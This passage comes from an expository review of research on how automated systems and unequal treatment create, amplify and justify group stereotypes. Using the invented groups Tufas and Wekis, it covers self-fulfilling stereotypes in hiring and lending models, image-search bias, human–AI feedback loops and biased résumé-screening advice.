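Synthetic text widened the gap in all four versions, while repeated training on human text did not. In the version where the gap later closed, the model was probably breaking down. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that starting with a fresh model each round partly protects against the widening. That was true for completed biographies, but with whole biographies the fresh models ended up with the wider gap.

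The results for single occupations are less reliable. In the version with the largest final gap, women's advantage over men in being recognised as nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points. But when the model was trained from scratch on completed biographies, that advantage went from 8 to 49 to 12 points over the last three rounds, which looks more like noise than a steadily growing stereotype.

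The model already had stereotypes from its earlier training, and the experiment shows them growing. No one gained or lost a job, and the data included no results from real decisions. The experiment is therefore evidence of how bias can grow between generations of a model, but not of how unequal hiring produces it. To test that, researchers could train a new model on the records of a hiring run with unequal results and then ask it about the groups.

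The amount of real data in the mix probably affects how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Wyllie and colleagues found that replacing half of the synthetic data with real data greatly slowed the decline. Proskurina and colleagues studied only gender, in English, with one small model, and they expect that larger models or better filtering of synthetic text could change the outcome.

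## When unequal treatment makes a stereotype come true

The stereotypes that players formed in Toma City were false, and the players' beliefs couldn't make them true. Outside a game, though, people respond to how employers treat them. If Wekis expect employers to turn them down for skilled jobs, many will reasonably decide that training isn't worth the money. Employers who believe that few Wekis have the skills will then be right, even if Wekis would have trained as often as Tufas if they had expected equal treatment.

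The standard account of this self-fulfilling stereotype is *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* by the economists Coate and Loury (1993). It builds on Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory, in which employers' prejudices could change workers' behavior in ways that confirmed those prejudices.

### How identical groups end up different

In the model, two groups of workers have the same range of training costs. Each worker decides whether to train before meeting an employer. The employer then sees the worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained, and offers either an ordinary job or a better-paid skilled one. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only trained workers do the skilled one well. Each job pays both groups the same, so employers can discriminate only in whom they choose for the skilled job.

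Training is worth the extra value of the skilled job, ω, multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it:

β = ω × (chance if trained − chance if untrained)

Workers train if it costs them no more than β. Both chances depend on the standard, s, that employers apply to test results, and employers apply an easier standard to a group if they believe that more of its members have trained. Call that believed share π, and let G(β) be the share of workers whose training costs β or less. The belief confirms itself when

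π = G(β(s(π)))

This equation can have several solutions. Employers can then hold one belief about Tufas and another about Wekis, and be right about both.

Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose the skilled job is worth an extra $10,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. Trained workers pass 40 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer loses three times as much by putting an untrained worker in the skilled job as it gains from a trained one, so it wants to be at least 75 per cent sure that a worker is trained.

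A pass proves that someone trained and a fail proves that they didn't, so everything depends on what employers do with unclear results.

| | Tufas: employers accept unclear results | Wekis: employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the skilled job if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the skilled job if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |
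| Share of unclear results that come from trained workers | 92% | 67% |
| Share of the group in skilled jobs | 84% | 16% |

Both policies are correct given the behaviour they produce. An unclear result is enough for a Tufa to meet the employer's 75 per cent threshold, but not for a Weki. Employers are worse off too, since under these assumptions they earn about four times as much per Tufa as per Weki.

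A group's outcome depends on employers' initial beliefs. In this example, if employers think that more than half of a group has trained, they will accept members with unclear results, and the share who train will move to 80 per cent. If they think it is less than half, the share will move to 40 per cent. A false stereotype, such as one formed because hardly anyone had tried hiring Wekis, could therefore lead to the worse outcome and become true.

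### Why accurate predictions don't settle the cause

Suppose an employer replaces its managers with a model trained on complete records, including the true skills of every rejected applicant. The model will correctly predict that 80 per cent of Tufas and 40 per cent of Wekis have trained, and more data will only make those figures more precise.

Hiring some Wekis at random would correct a false stereotype that they perform badly, but it would confirm a self-fulfilled one like this one, because most of the Wekis hired would in fact be untrained. The records contain no Wekis who expected equal treatment when they decided whether to train, so those records alone can't show whether such people would have trained.

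A common fairness check, which tests whether an employer treats equally risky applicants alike, would also miss the problem. This employer would pass because it applies the same 75 per cent bar to everyone and its estimates for individuals are accurate in both groups.

Coate and Loury point out that it is a mistake to attribute the gap to the group's inherent limitations, since group membership predicts skill only because employers expect it to. Whether it is fair to act on such a prediction is a separate question, but the prediction's accuracy is no evidence that the difference arose independently of the system or others like it.

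One employer among many couldn't stop this mechanism alone, even if it understood how the mechanism worked. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so a single firm's more generous policy hardly changes their decision. A firm deciding whom to promote from its own staff is better placed, since it could try different standards and see how people responded. A screening system used by most employers in an industry might have the same power, because workers would prepare for its standard.

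### When a quota removes the stereotype

Coate and Loury mainly asked whether a temporary policy could permanently end the stereotype. The policy they studied requires employers to put the same share of each group in skilled jobs. They agreed that a simpler rule, requiring equal treatment for equal test results, would work, but a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer sees.

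People have little reason to train for a skilled job that hardly anyone gets. A quota can make training worthwhile by giving Wekis more chances, but it can also make the job so easy to get that training becomes pointless.

In the worked example, if Wekis make up less than about 19 per cent of workers, the cheapest way for employers to meet the quota is to leave their treatment of Tufas alone and give skilled jobs to Wekis who failed the test. At first they have to accept two-thirds of those who fail. Wekis notice that they will probably get the job without training, and the share who train drops from 40 to 27 per cent. Employers then have to accept even more who fail, and the share who train eventually settles at 20 per cent. Both groups now have 84 per cent of their members in skilled jobs, but the gap in skills has grown from 40 points to 60. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.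 If the government lifted the quota, employers would go back to rejecting Wekis with unclear results.

If Wekis make up between 19 and 50 per cent of workers, accepting so many failures costs too much. Employers instead accept every Weki with an unclear result and, for a while, turn down some Tufas with unclear results. Wekis now face the standard that Tufas used to face, and 80 per cent of them train. Tufas train less during the adjustment, but eventually 80 per cent of each group trains and the quota is no longer needed.

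More generally, Coate and Loury proved that a quota always ends the difference in beliefs if easing the standard for a group always puts more of its members in the skilled job, even after any drop in training. As a rough guide, they expect this condition to hold where the test is poor at identifying who trained, or where training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. They showed that where the condition fails, a patronising equilibrium exists for some combinations of group sizes and pay-offs, but they don't estimate how common those combinations are. They also warn that equal beliefs aren't always an improvement, since employers could come to think as badly of Tufas as they did of Wekis.

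Coate and Loury's preferred alternative is to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting a skilled job, which raises the reward for training, whatever standard employers use. Paying employers to promote these workers could, like a quota, lead employers to lower the standard too far. The bonus won't encourage training if employers never give anyone from the group a skilled job, because nobody will expect to collect it. Coate and Loury concluded that a quota might then be the only way to make progress.

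### What happens when people play the game

Quotas have worked better in laboratory tests than in theory. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears. They didn't get the patronising outcome, because players in the workers' role trained more than the model predicted. They attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. In the worked example, an untrained Weki under the quota gets the skilled job 80 per cent of the time and a trained one always gets it. Many people would train to remove the remaining doubt even when the better odds aren't worth the effort.

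Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, set up a simple labour market in which firms came to discriminate, then paid the firms to hire the workers they had been avoiding. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and length made little difference. This is a better result than we would expect from Coate and Loury's warning about employer subsidies, but it doesn't show that the gains will last after a subsidy ends.

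These experiments show that the mechanism can operate when experimenters set the costs and pay-offs, but a player who buys "training" in a game is making a much smaller decision than a teenager choosing whether to stay in school. Neither the experiments nor the theory shows how much of any real gap in skills comes from employers' expectations.

### A temporary rule for entry-level jobs

Computer scientists have adapted these ideas to automated hiring. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) gives a different reason why a disadvantaged group trains less. In its model, a group's standing is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. A group with low standing has fewer resources to pass on, so its next generation pays more for the same education.

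This makes group-blind hiring less fair over time than it sounds. Suppose every firm requires the same level of training from everyone. Training costs Wekis more, so only the abler Wekis qualify, while Tufas of average ability qualify too. Fewer Wekis go on to do well, so their group's standing stays low and their children face the same high costs. The gap between the groups can last indefinitely, even though firms treat equally trained people equally.

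Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to entry-level jobs, where firms must hire from each group in proportion to its size. Firms still choose the best-trained applicants within each group. Workers then move into a permanent market, where firms hire on individual track records with no quota. More Wekis get the chance to build a record, which raises the group's standing and lowers the cost of training for the next generation.

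They proved that, under their assumptions, the gap shrinks each round. For example, if each round left 70 per cent of the previous gap, a 20-point difference would fall below one point after nine rounds. By then firms would choose proportional numbers even without the rule.

This quota avoids the patronising trap largely because firms in the model see how much training each applicant has. The standard for Wekis is lower at first, but firms hire nobody who doesn't meet it. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a test result and end up promoting people who didn't train at all. Whether a real hiring quota helps or backfires may therefore depend on how well employers can observe skill.

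The convergence result also depends on strong assumptions. The groups must have the same distribution of ability, and the proof requires that a gap in standing never leads to a larger gap in training. If a small difference in standing caused a much larger difference in training, the groups might not converge.

Hu and Chen argue that the final outcome can leave nobody worse off when firms want more skilled workers than they can find. They reason that the Tufas who lose their entry-level places wouldn't have kept a skilled job in the permanent market. That is true within the model, although those Tufas would still lose their entry-level pay.

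### Loans that lower credit scores

A lending decision can change how creditworthy someone is. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how a disadvantaged group's average score changes when a bank has to follow a fairness rule.

The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

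where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those who do. People who don't get a loan keep the score they had.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 67 per cent. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it wants a repayment chance of at least 80 per cent. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 per cent chance and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank lends to the safest people first.

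| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 50% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +3 |
| 78% | 0 |
| 90% | −4.5 |

Lending somewhat more than the bank would like helps the group, because the next 20 people would mostly gain from a loan, even though they are unprofitable for the bank. Once the bank lends to more than 40 per cent of the group, each extra loan does more harm than good on average. Above 50 per cent, the group does worse than it would with no fairness rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 78 per cent, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

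Now suppose the law requires equal lending rates, and the bank would otherwise choose to lend to 90 per cent of the other group. If that group is much larger, the bank will comply by lending to nearly 90 per cent of the smaller one. The rates look fair at first, but a year later the smaller group has a lower average score, and a lender who thought its members were bad risks has better evidence for that belief. As with Coate and Loury's quota, the danger is greatest for a small minority, because the institution loses less by changing how it treats the minority than by changing how it treats everyone else.

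An alternative rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Liu and colleagues found that this rule can also help or harm the disadvantaged group, and that neither rule is better in every setting. In some cases, equal opportunity leads the bank to lend less to that group than it would for profit alone.

A fairness rule may still be justified, because the bank's own policy can let the gap between groups widen, even though it never lowers the group's average score in this model. The case for a rule is stronger if the bank holds a false stereotype and underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then lends too little to begin with and a rule can help more.

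Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found results consistent with it. The scores were real, but the researchers simulated the loans and their consequences, and their model covers only one round of lending.

A follow-up paper, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), found conditions in which the lender gains from being more generous. If borrowers on the edge of being profitable tend to become better customers after a first loan, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight would be no worse off with a somewhat fairer policy once borrowers' scores had changed. With the same kind of credit data, this held for small weights on fairness when the lender counted gains and losses only on the loans it made.

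The result is more troubling when the lender's goal is accuracy. A borrower with a 50 per cent chance of repaying is the hardest to predict. If a loan goes badly and that chance falls to 20 per cent, the lender can reject the next application and be right 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy has improved because the borrower's prospects have got worse. Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that a gain for the lender after deployment doesn't show that borrowers are better off. For the same reason, rising accuracy over time is weak evidence that a system has done no damage.

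### What people imagine for themselves

Workers in all of these models know their options and weigh what each would require. But people may also fail to consider a career because they have never pictured someone like themselves in it. Liu and colleagues give the example of computer advertisements in the 1980s, which targeted men and arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing.

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* makes a similar argument about generated text and images. It defines aspirational harm as a distortion or narrowing of the shared ideas, pictures and stories that people use to imagine what they could become. This differs from representational harm because the picture doesn't have to be insulting or inaccurate. Repeatedly showing women as carers may be flattering and match the statistics, but it still makes other lives harder to imagine. Showing more successful women wouldn't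 necessarily solve the problem. If a careers chatbot shows girls many female engineers who are all tough and happy in male-dominated offices, a girl who isn't like that could conclude that engineering isn't for her.

The paper gives three reasons to worry about AI more than about films or advertising. Chatbots adapt to each user in private, where nobody else can challenge what they suggest. Writers, designers and advertisers use the same tools, so the influence also reaches people who never open a chatbot. A few companies supply most of the systems, so an odd pattern in one model's output could spread much further than one in a single director's films.

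If this is right, it would make the loop in Coate and Loury's model harder to break. A bonus for getting a skilled job does little for someone who has never thought of applying. Fewer people from the group would train for skilled jobs, and the next AI model would learn from records that included few of them.

The evidence so far is thin. The paper's argument is mainly philosophical, and its careers chatbot is hypothetical. In an informal test, the image generator DALL-E drew Iranian schoolgirls in the year 2040, after protests in which real schoolgirls had demanded an end to compulsory hijab. The pictures included drones and holographic tablets, but the political rules hadn't changed. The test shows what one system drew by default and, by the paper's own account, isn't a systematic audit. It also didn't measure whether such pictures change anyone's ambitions. The paper cites research in which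 skewed AI depictions did not reliably predict what viewers came to believe, because the effect depended on who the viewers were and what they already thought. To establish a link between depictions and ambitions, researchers would have to follow people who had seen different depictions and compare the courses and jobs they later chose.

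## How people who see unequal outcomes infer group differences

Someone who visits a hospital and notices that the doctors are Tufas and the janitors are Wekis may form a belief about both groups. The visitor hasn't hired anyone, seen a hire succeed or fail, or learned how the hospital chose its staff. There is good evidence that seeing only who does which job can be enough to create a stereotype.

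### From a job to a trait

Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed in the 1980s, explains how people infer group differences from unequal outcomes. People see members of a group in some jobs more often than in others, doing what those jobs require, such as comforting a patient or giving orders. They then attribute the behaviour to the person's character, which psychologists call correspondent inference, and extend the trait to the whole group. A nurse who speaks gently may well be a gentle person, but speaking gently is also part of the job, so someone who sees nurses only at work can't tell whether the behaviour comes from the person or the job.

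The theory began as an explanation of gender stereotypes. In *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, Eagly and Steffen (1984) considered two reasons why people might think of women as caring and men as assertive: women tend to hold lower-status jobs, and more women than men are homemakers. Their experiments supported only the second reason. Participants saw homemakers of either sex as caring and employees of either sex as assertive.

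Real women and men might also differ in personality for other reasons, so a cleaner test needs groups with the same personalities. In 1990, Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst invented two groups, the Orinthians and the Ackmians, who lived on a distant planet. Participants read descriptions of individual members that listed their jobs and a few personality traits. Most members of one group raised children and most members of the other worked in the city, but the two groups had the same personalities on average. Participants still came to see the first group as more caring and the second as more assertive.

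The stereotypes were stronger when participants first had to explain why the two groups did different work, and also when the description presented the groups as separate species instead of separate cultures. So participants seem to have used the stereotypes partly to explain the division of labour, not only to summarise what they had read.

### Real groups and their typical jobs

Koenig and Eagly (2014), in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, tested the theory on a wide range of American groups, including Hispanics, senior citizens, the rich and high school dropouts. They first asked people to name jobs in which each group was unusually common. The answers were fairly accurate. For the 14 groups that official labour statistics covered, members were on average 1.93 times as common in the named jobs as in the workforce as a whole.

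Next, 505 people in and around Chicago rated either groups or jobs on warmth and on a combined scale of assertiveness and competence. Koenig and Eagly compared each group's stereotype with the average rating of the group's three most typical jobs. For senior citizens, these were store clerk, store greeter and volunteer. The correlation was 0.73 for warmth and 0.87 for assertiveness and competence. When they paired groups with jobs at random, the average correlations were close to zero.

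A correlation like this could also arise because stereotypes about a group shape how people see its jobs. People might think of landscaping as low-skilled work, for example, because they associate it with Hispanics. Koenig and Eagly therefore repeated the comparison without job titles. In one study, 123 people rated lists of tasks, such as taking payments and cleaning a kitchen. In another, 48 students rated six broad types of work, and the researchers used official job profiles to turn those ratings into scores for each job. The correlations were still 0.54 and 0.53 for warmth, and 0.80 and 0.83 for the other scale.

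These two studies make it less likely that people judge jobs by who does them. But they don't rule out the possibility that employers steer groups towards jobs that fit an existing stereotype, which would produce the same correlations. Koenig and Eagly accept that this also happens and describe jobs and stereotypes as supporting each other.

In their last study, an experiment, they told 623 people that demographers expected a certain group to become common in certain jobs within 25 to 30 years. The group was Asians, Hispanics, Black men, Black women, White men or White women, and the jobs were ones currently typical of one of these six groups. Participants then guessed how society would see the group in 2040. Their average warmth rating for White men was 2.96 out of 7 if White men kept their present jobs, and 4.64 if they moved into jobs typical of White women, such as teaching and nursing.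 Future jobs affected the ratings more than the group itself did. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of how much each factor matters, was 0.16 to 0.21 for jobs across the three traits measured, and 0.03 or 0.04 for the group.

That is a large difference, but the experiment measured predictions. Participants had to assume that the forecast was correct, and they had little information besides the jobs. The result shows that people expect stereotypes to follow jobs, but it doesn't establish that they do.

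Actual stereotypes probably change more slowly. When a few members of a group enter a new line of work, people often treat them as exceptions. The image of the job can also shift towards the stereotype of the newcomers. And a new job may call for the same traits as the old one. Koenig and Eagly use this last point to explain why Americans still think of women as caring after decades of women moving into paid work. Many of these women became nurses, teachers and secretaries. Similarly, moving Wekis from dishwashing to cleaning would give a hospital visitor little reason to think differently of them.

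The hospital visitor is right that the doctors are Tufas but makes a mistake in inferring the Tufas' traits from their jobs. Counting the doctors more carefully wouldn't correct that mistake. As Koenig and Eagly point out, neither the distribution of jobs nor the traits people infer from it can show what caused the difference between the groups.

### Pictures of people at work

Few people visit enough workplaces to know who does most jobs, so they rely partly on pictures, many of which now come from search engines. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites 2015 work by Kay which found that search results could shift people's estimates of an occupation's gender mix by about 7 per cent.

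Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, studied both the source of such a pattern and its effect on viewers. A research assistant searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of each of 37 countries, through connections that made the search appear to come from that country, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum, had a higher proportion of men in their results. A second round in 52 countries three months later gave a similar result, with a correlation of about 0.5, so inequality statistically accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The unexplained differences could be large. Women made up about 70 per cent of the people in Belgium's results, compared with about half in Iceland's and 10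 per cent in Hungary's and Turkey's.

The researchers then showed 130 Americans image search results for occupations that hardly anyone knows (chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker, or wig maker), so that participants would have few opinions about who did them. Some results had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. Before seeing any pictures, most participants assumed that a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, participants named a woman in 58 per cent of answers if they had seen balanced results, and in 31 per cent if they had seen mostly men.

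Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant based only on a photograph of each. They were about 24 percentage points more likely to pick the woman after seeing balanced pictures. Pictures of people already doing a job can therefore influence who gets hired next, at least when people have almost no other information.

In this experiment, most of the effect came from the balanced pictures. People's assumptions already favoured men, and the pictures of men changed them little. In a later experiment with 137 people, mostly male pictures did strengthen the assumption, but mostly female pictures shifted it about three times as much in the other direction. Biased search results may therefore do more to preserve a common assumption than to create it.

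What participants learned also differs from a stereotype in the sense of social role theory. Someone who sees ninety male wig-makers and ten female ones has a decent reason to think that most wig-makers are men, which is different from thinking that men are better at the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that this belief about who does the job statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on hiring. But they didn't vary the belief separately from the pictures, so this finding is weaker evidence of a causal chain than the comparison between the two sets of pictures.

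Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked in *Online images amplify gender bias* whether pictures have more influence than text. They collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". For the 685 occupations they could match with US labour statistics, about 57.5 per cent of the faces were male on average, compared with 54 per cent of actual workers. Gender associations in news text for the same occupations were close to neutral. Photographs almost always show a person's sex, which text can leave out.

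In one experiment, 423 Americans used Google to search for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of them, or unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each of 22 searches, they rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men. On a scale of strength from 0 to 1, the associations of people who searched for pictures were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. Reading descriptions made no detectable difference. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among those who read descriptions and −0.62 among those who searched for pictures, where −1 means entirely female.

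An average shift of 0.06 is small, but it came from about half an hour of searching by participants who had seen pictures of people at work all their lives. As with the wig-makers, the ratings were about which sex people associated with a job, not how capable or kind women and men are.

### Learning from a model's answers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people can also pick up a bias by working with a model for a while. Their first experiment did not involve social groups, which made it easier to measure exactly how wrong people were.

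Fifty people looked at sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified the sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

Another fifty people then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before they saw the network's. At first they showed almost no bias, answering "more sad" 50 per cent of the time, but in the last of six blocks they gave that answer 61 per cent of the time. Because they answered first, they can't simply have copied the network's answer to each set, and had instead learned its general tendency.

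The network amplified the bias because the human answers it learned from were inconsistent, and people then adopted most of the amplified bias. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because the tilt was the only pattern it could learn. Employers' judgements of applicants are also inconsistent, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

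When the researchers replaced the network with people, the bias did not grow. In other versions, they misled participants about where the answers came from. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after a disagreement.

| Where the answers came from | What participants believed | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Neural network | 33% |
| Neural network | Another person | 17% |
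| Other people | Neural network | 32% |
| Other people | Another person | 11% |

Participants deferred to answers labeled "AI" almost regardless of where the answers came from. Participants' own tendency to answer "more sad" depended on both the label and the source, and it grew most when the answers came from the network and participants knew it.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. One algorithm they worked with overstated the figure by about 25 points. Their own estimates drifted upwards by only about 2 points over 30 trials. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates by about as much as the biased one distorted them. But participants thought the accurate one had influenced them far more, which gave them less reason to correct for the biased one's influence.

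For the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing any generated pictures and 38.2 per cent of the time after a series of brief exposures to them. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28.4 per cent of the time before and 27.3 per cent after.

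The pictures therefore moved choices by about 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no exact right answer, but the pictures contained no real information about who manages money, and most of the people in them didn't exist.

### Screening résumés with a biased assistant

When employers use AI for recruiting, the software often recommends applicants and a person makes the final choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a biased recommendation changes that choice.

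The study's 528 participants screened applicants for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. The résumés indicated race through names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

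Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues counted how often the majority was White. Each person did the task once without advice, then three times with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Some recommendations were neutral, and some always favoured one race. Others favoured White applicants about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on tests of real language models, and others favoured the other applicants about as often.

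The table gives the estimated share of decisions in which people chose a White majority, over 1,526 usable trials.

| Share of recommendations that favoured White applicants | People's choices, well-paid jobs | People's choices, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |

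When the AI's advice was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations, but when the bias was extreme, they followed it slightly less closely. People in the study followed the AI's preference up to 90 per cent of the time, though about half of them would have chosen a White majority anyway. The extreme advice changed about 40 in every 100 decisions, which is still a very large effect.

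The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The four serious applicants were about equally good, time was short, and participants would not have to work with the person they picked, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Recruiters with a clear favourite might resist more, and Wilson and colleagues recommend studying experienced professionals. But it is not unusual for recruiters to have many similar applications and a deadline.

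### What reduced the bias

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test, which employers often use in unconscious bias training, is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people pair, for example, White faces with high status. People who took it first were less inclined to match race with job status in the stereotypical way. In the comparisons with Black and Hispanic applicants, for example, their preference for those applicants in well-paid jobs was about 13 percentage points higher.

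The University of Washington's summary of the research overstates this as a 13 per cent drop in bias. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. More importantly, the pattern concerned task order and job status. It doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased recommendation, which is what an employer would want to know.

Wilson and colleagues asked participants afterwards how important the AI's recommendations had been to them. Those who answered "not important" were still influenced, mainly by advice that went against the usual racial stereotype. Extreme advice that fitted the stereotype changed their decisions by an average of 4 percentage points, while extreme advice in the opposite direction changed them by 49. This was an exploratory analysis, so the exact figures may not hold up. Participants may have recognised the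 familiar prejudice and discounted it, but failed to notice the unfamiliar one.

If that is right, people may miss biases that a system develops through its own decisions. A recruiter may know that software can favor White men for management, but not that it might come to prefer Tufas for medicine, or graduates of one college for sales, because of a few early successes. Wilson and colleagues similarly want training to cover biases that emerge within AI systems as well as those already common in society.

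### Compliance and belief

Wilson and colleagues measured what people did while the recommendations were on the screen. Participants rated the competence of the racial groups only once, at the end of a session that took about 25 minutes. The researchers used those ratings to predict decisions, but neither the ratings nor the scores on the implicit test helped explain who followed the advice. The study shows that people followed the recommendations, which they could do without believing anything new about the people the recommendations favoured.

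The same data could provide a little evidence about whether biased recommendations change beliefs. Each participant was randomly assigned biased recommendations that were either all labelled as fitting the stereotype or all labelled as going against it. If either set changed participants' opinions, the final competence ratings should differ between the two groups of participants. This comparison would be a direct test, although a difference after three short screening tasks would be surprising.

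A recruiter who follows the software's recommendations can still sustain part of the feedback loop, whatever they privately think of Wekis. If the recruiter accepts the software's preference for Tufas, the company's records will contain more Tufa hires, each with a human signature. A later model trained on those records cannot distinguish independent human judgements from accepted recommendations. People who look around the office will also see the result.

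### Seeing what a system has actually decided

Most of these experiments showed people pictures or advice. A test of whether an AI system's allocations create stereotypes in observers would have to show participants who got which job over many decisions. The Toma City experiment, in which observers formed stereotypes from another player's game, comes closest. But the player was a person, and the observers saw each hire succeed or fail, which outsiders rarely do.

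It is still reasonable to expect the same effect from an AI system. In Hoffman and Hurst's experiment, the division of labour was enough to create a stereotype, although the groups' personalities were the same. Social role theory doesn't require a human employer to have made the division. If software assigns Wekis to cleaning jobs, the hospital visitor sees the same thing as if a prejudiced manager had assigned them.

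Knowing that software made the decisions could strengthen or weaken the effect. Participants in the faces experiment gave much more weight to an answer that they thought came from an AI system, so they might also treat an AI system's allocations as better evidence of ability. Someone who knew that the software had just repeated its first lucky choices might draw no conclusion from them. Researchers could test this by showing several sets of observers the same forty hires from the language-model hiring game. They could tell one set that an AI system had made the choices, another that a human manager had, and a third that a lottery had, and then ask how warm and competent each group of candidates seemed.

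There is also very little evidence about how long such beliefs last. Vlasceanu and Amodio tested people immediately after they saw the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that how long their effect persists still needs study. In the longest follow-up among these experiments on AI and search, Guilbeault and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test on gender, science and the arts immediately after the searches and again three days later. At the second test, only the people who had searched for pictures still showed significantly more bias than the comparison group.

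Guilbeault and colleagues rightly treat that finding as suggestive. Researchers disagree about how reliable the test is, and its scores varied more between the team's two studies than people's stated opinions did. In the first round, the difference between people who saw pictures and people who read text was not significant (p = 0.09). The test also measured a broad association between men and science, so it doesn't show that people remembered the gender mix of the occupations they had looked up.

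At work, repeated exposure may matter more than a single exposure, since staff at the hospital see who the doctors are every day. In the faces experiment, people's bias kept growing as they spent more time with the network, within a single session. None of these experiments tested what happens when people see the same pattern week after week, as they do in a real workplace, or when the pattern changes after they have got used to it.

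## How the resulting beliefs come to justify the disparity

Someone can believe that Tufas make better doctors than Wekis and still object that Tufas hold all the medical posts. They might think the difference in ability is itself unfair, for example because Weki schools have no science teachers. To accept the arrangement as fair, people must also believe, roughly, that the gap comes from what Tufas and Wekis are like and that nobody has done anything wrong. *Thinking Structurally*, a 2022 review of how people explain inequality, gives engineering as an example. Two people may agree that engineering has more men than women, but one thinks society gives men more support and the other thinks men are better at maths.

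The second explanation justifies the disparity with a stereotype. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whom Rauh and colleagues cite, called stereotypes that excuse oppression "controlling images". Psychologists disagree about why people so often settle on such explanations. Some think people want to see their society as fair. Others think people take the first explanation that comes to mind, which is usually about the groups themselves.

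### A motive to defend existing arrangements

Older theories held that stereotypes protect the people who hold them, or their group. For example, a landlord who thinks his tenants are lazy can avoid feeling bad about the rent he charges. In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) pointed out that these theories can't explain why disadvantaged people often hold negative stereotypes of their own group, or why groups with different interests share the same stereotypes. In a 1982 study they cite, Black and Hispanic Americans had about the same stereotypes of one another as white Americans had of them.

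Jost and Banaji proposed that people also engage in system justification, meaning they come to see existing social arrangements as legitimate even at a cost to themselves or their group. They expected stereotypes to accompany any system that separates people into roles or ranks, because people in it tend to look for an explanation that makes the separation acceptable. How the separation began shouldn't matter, so a division of labour that software produced by chance could attract stereotypes just as an old class system does.

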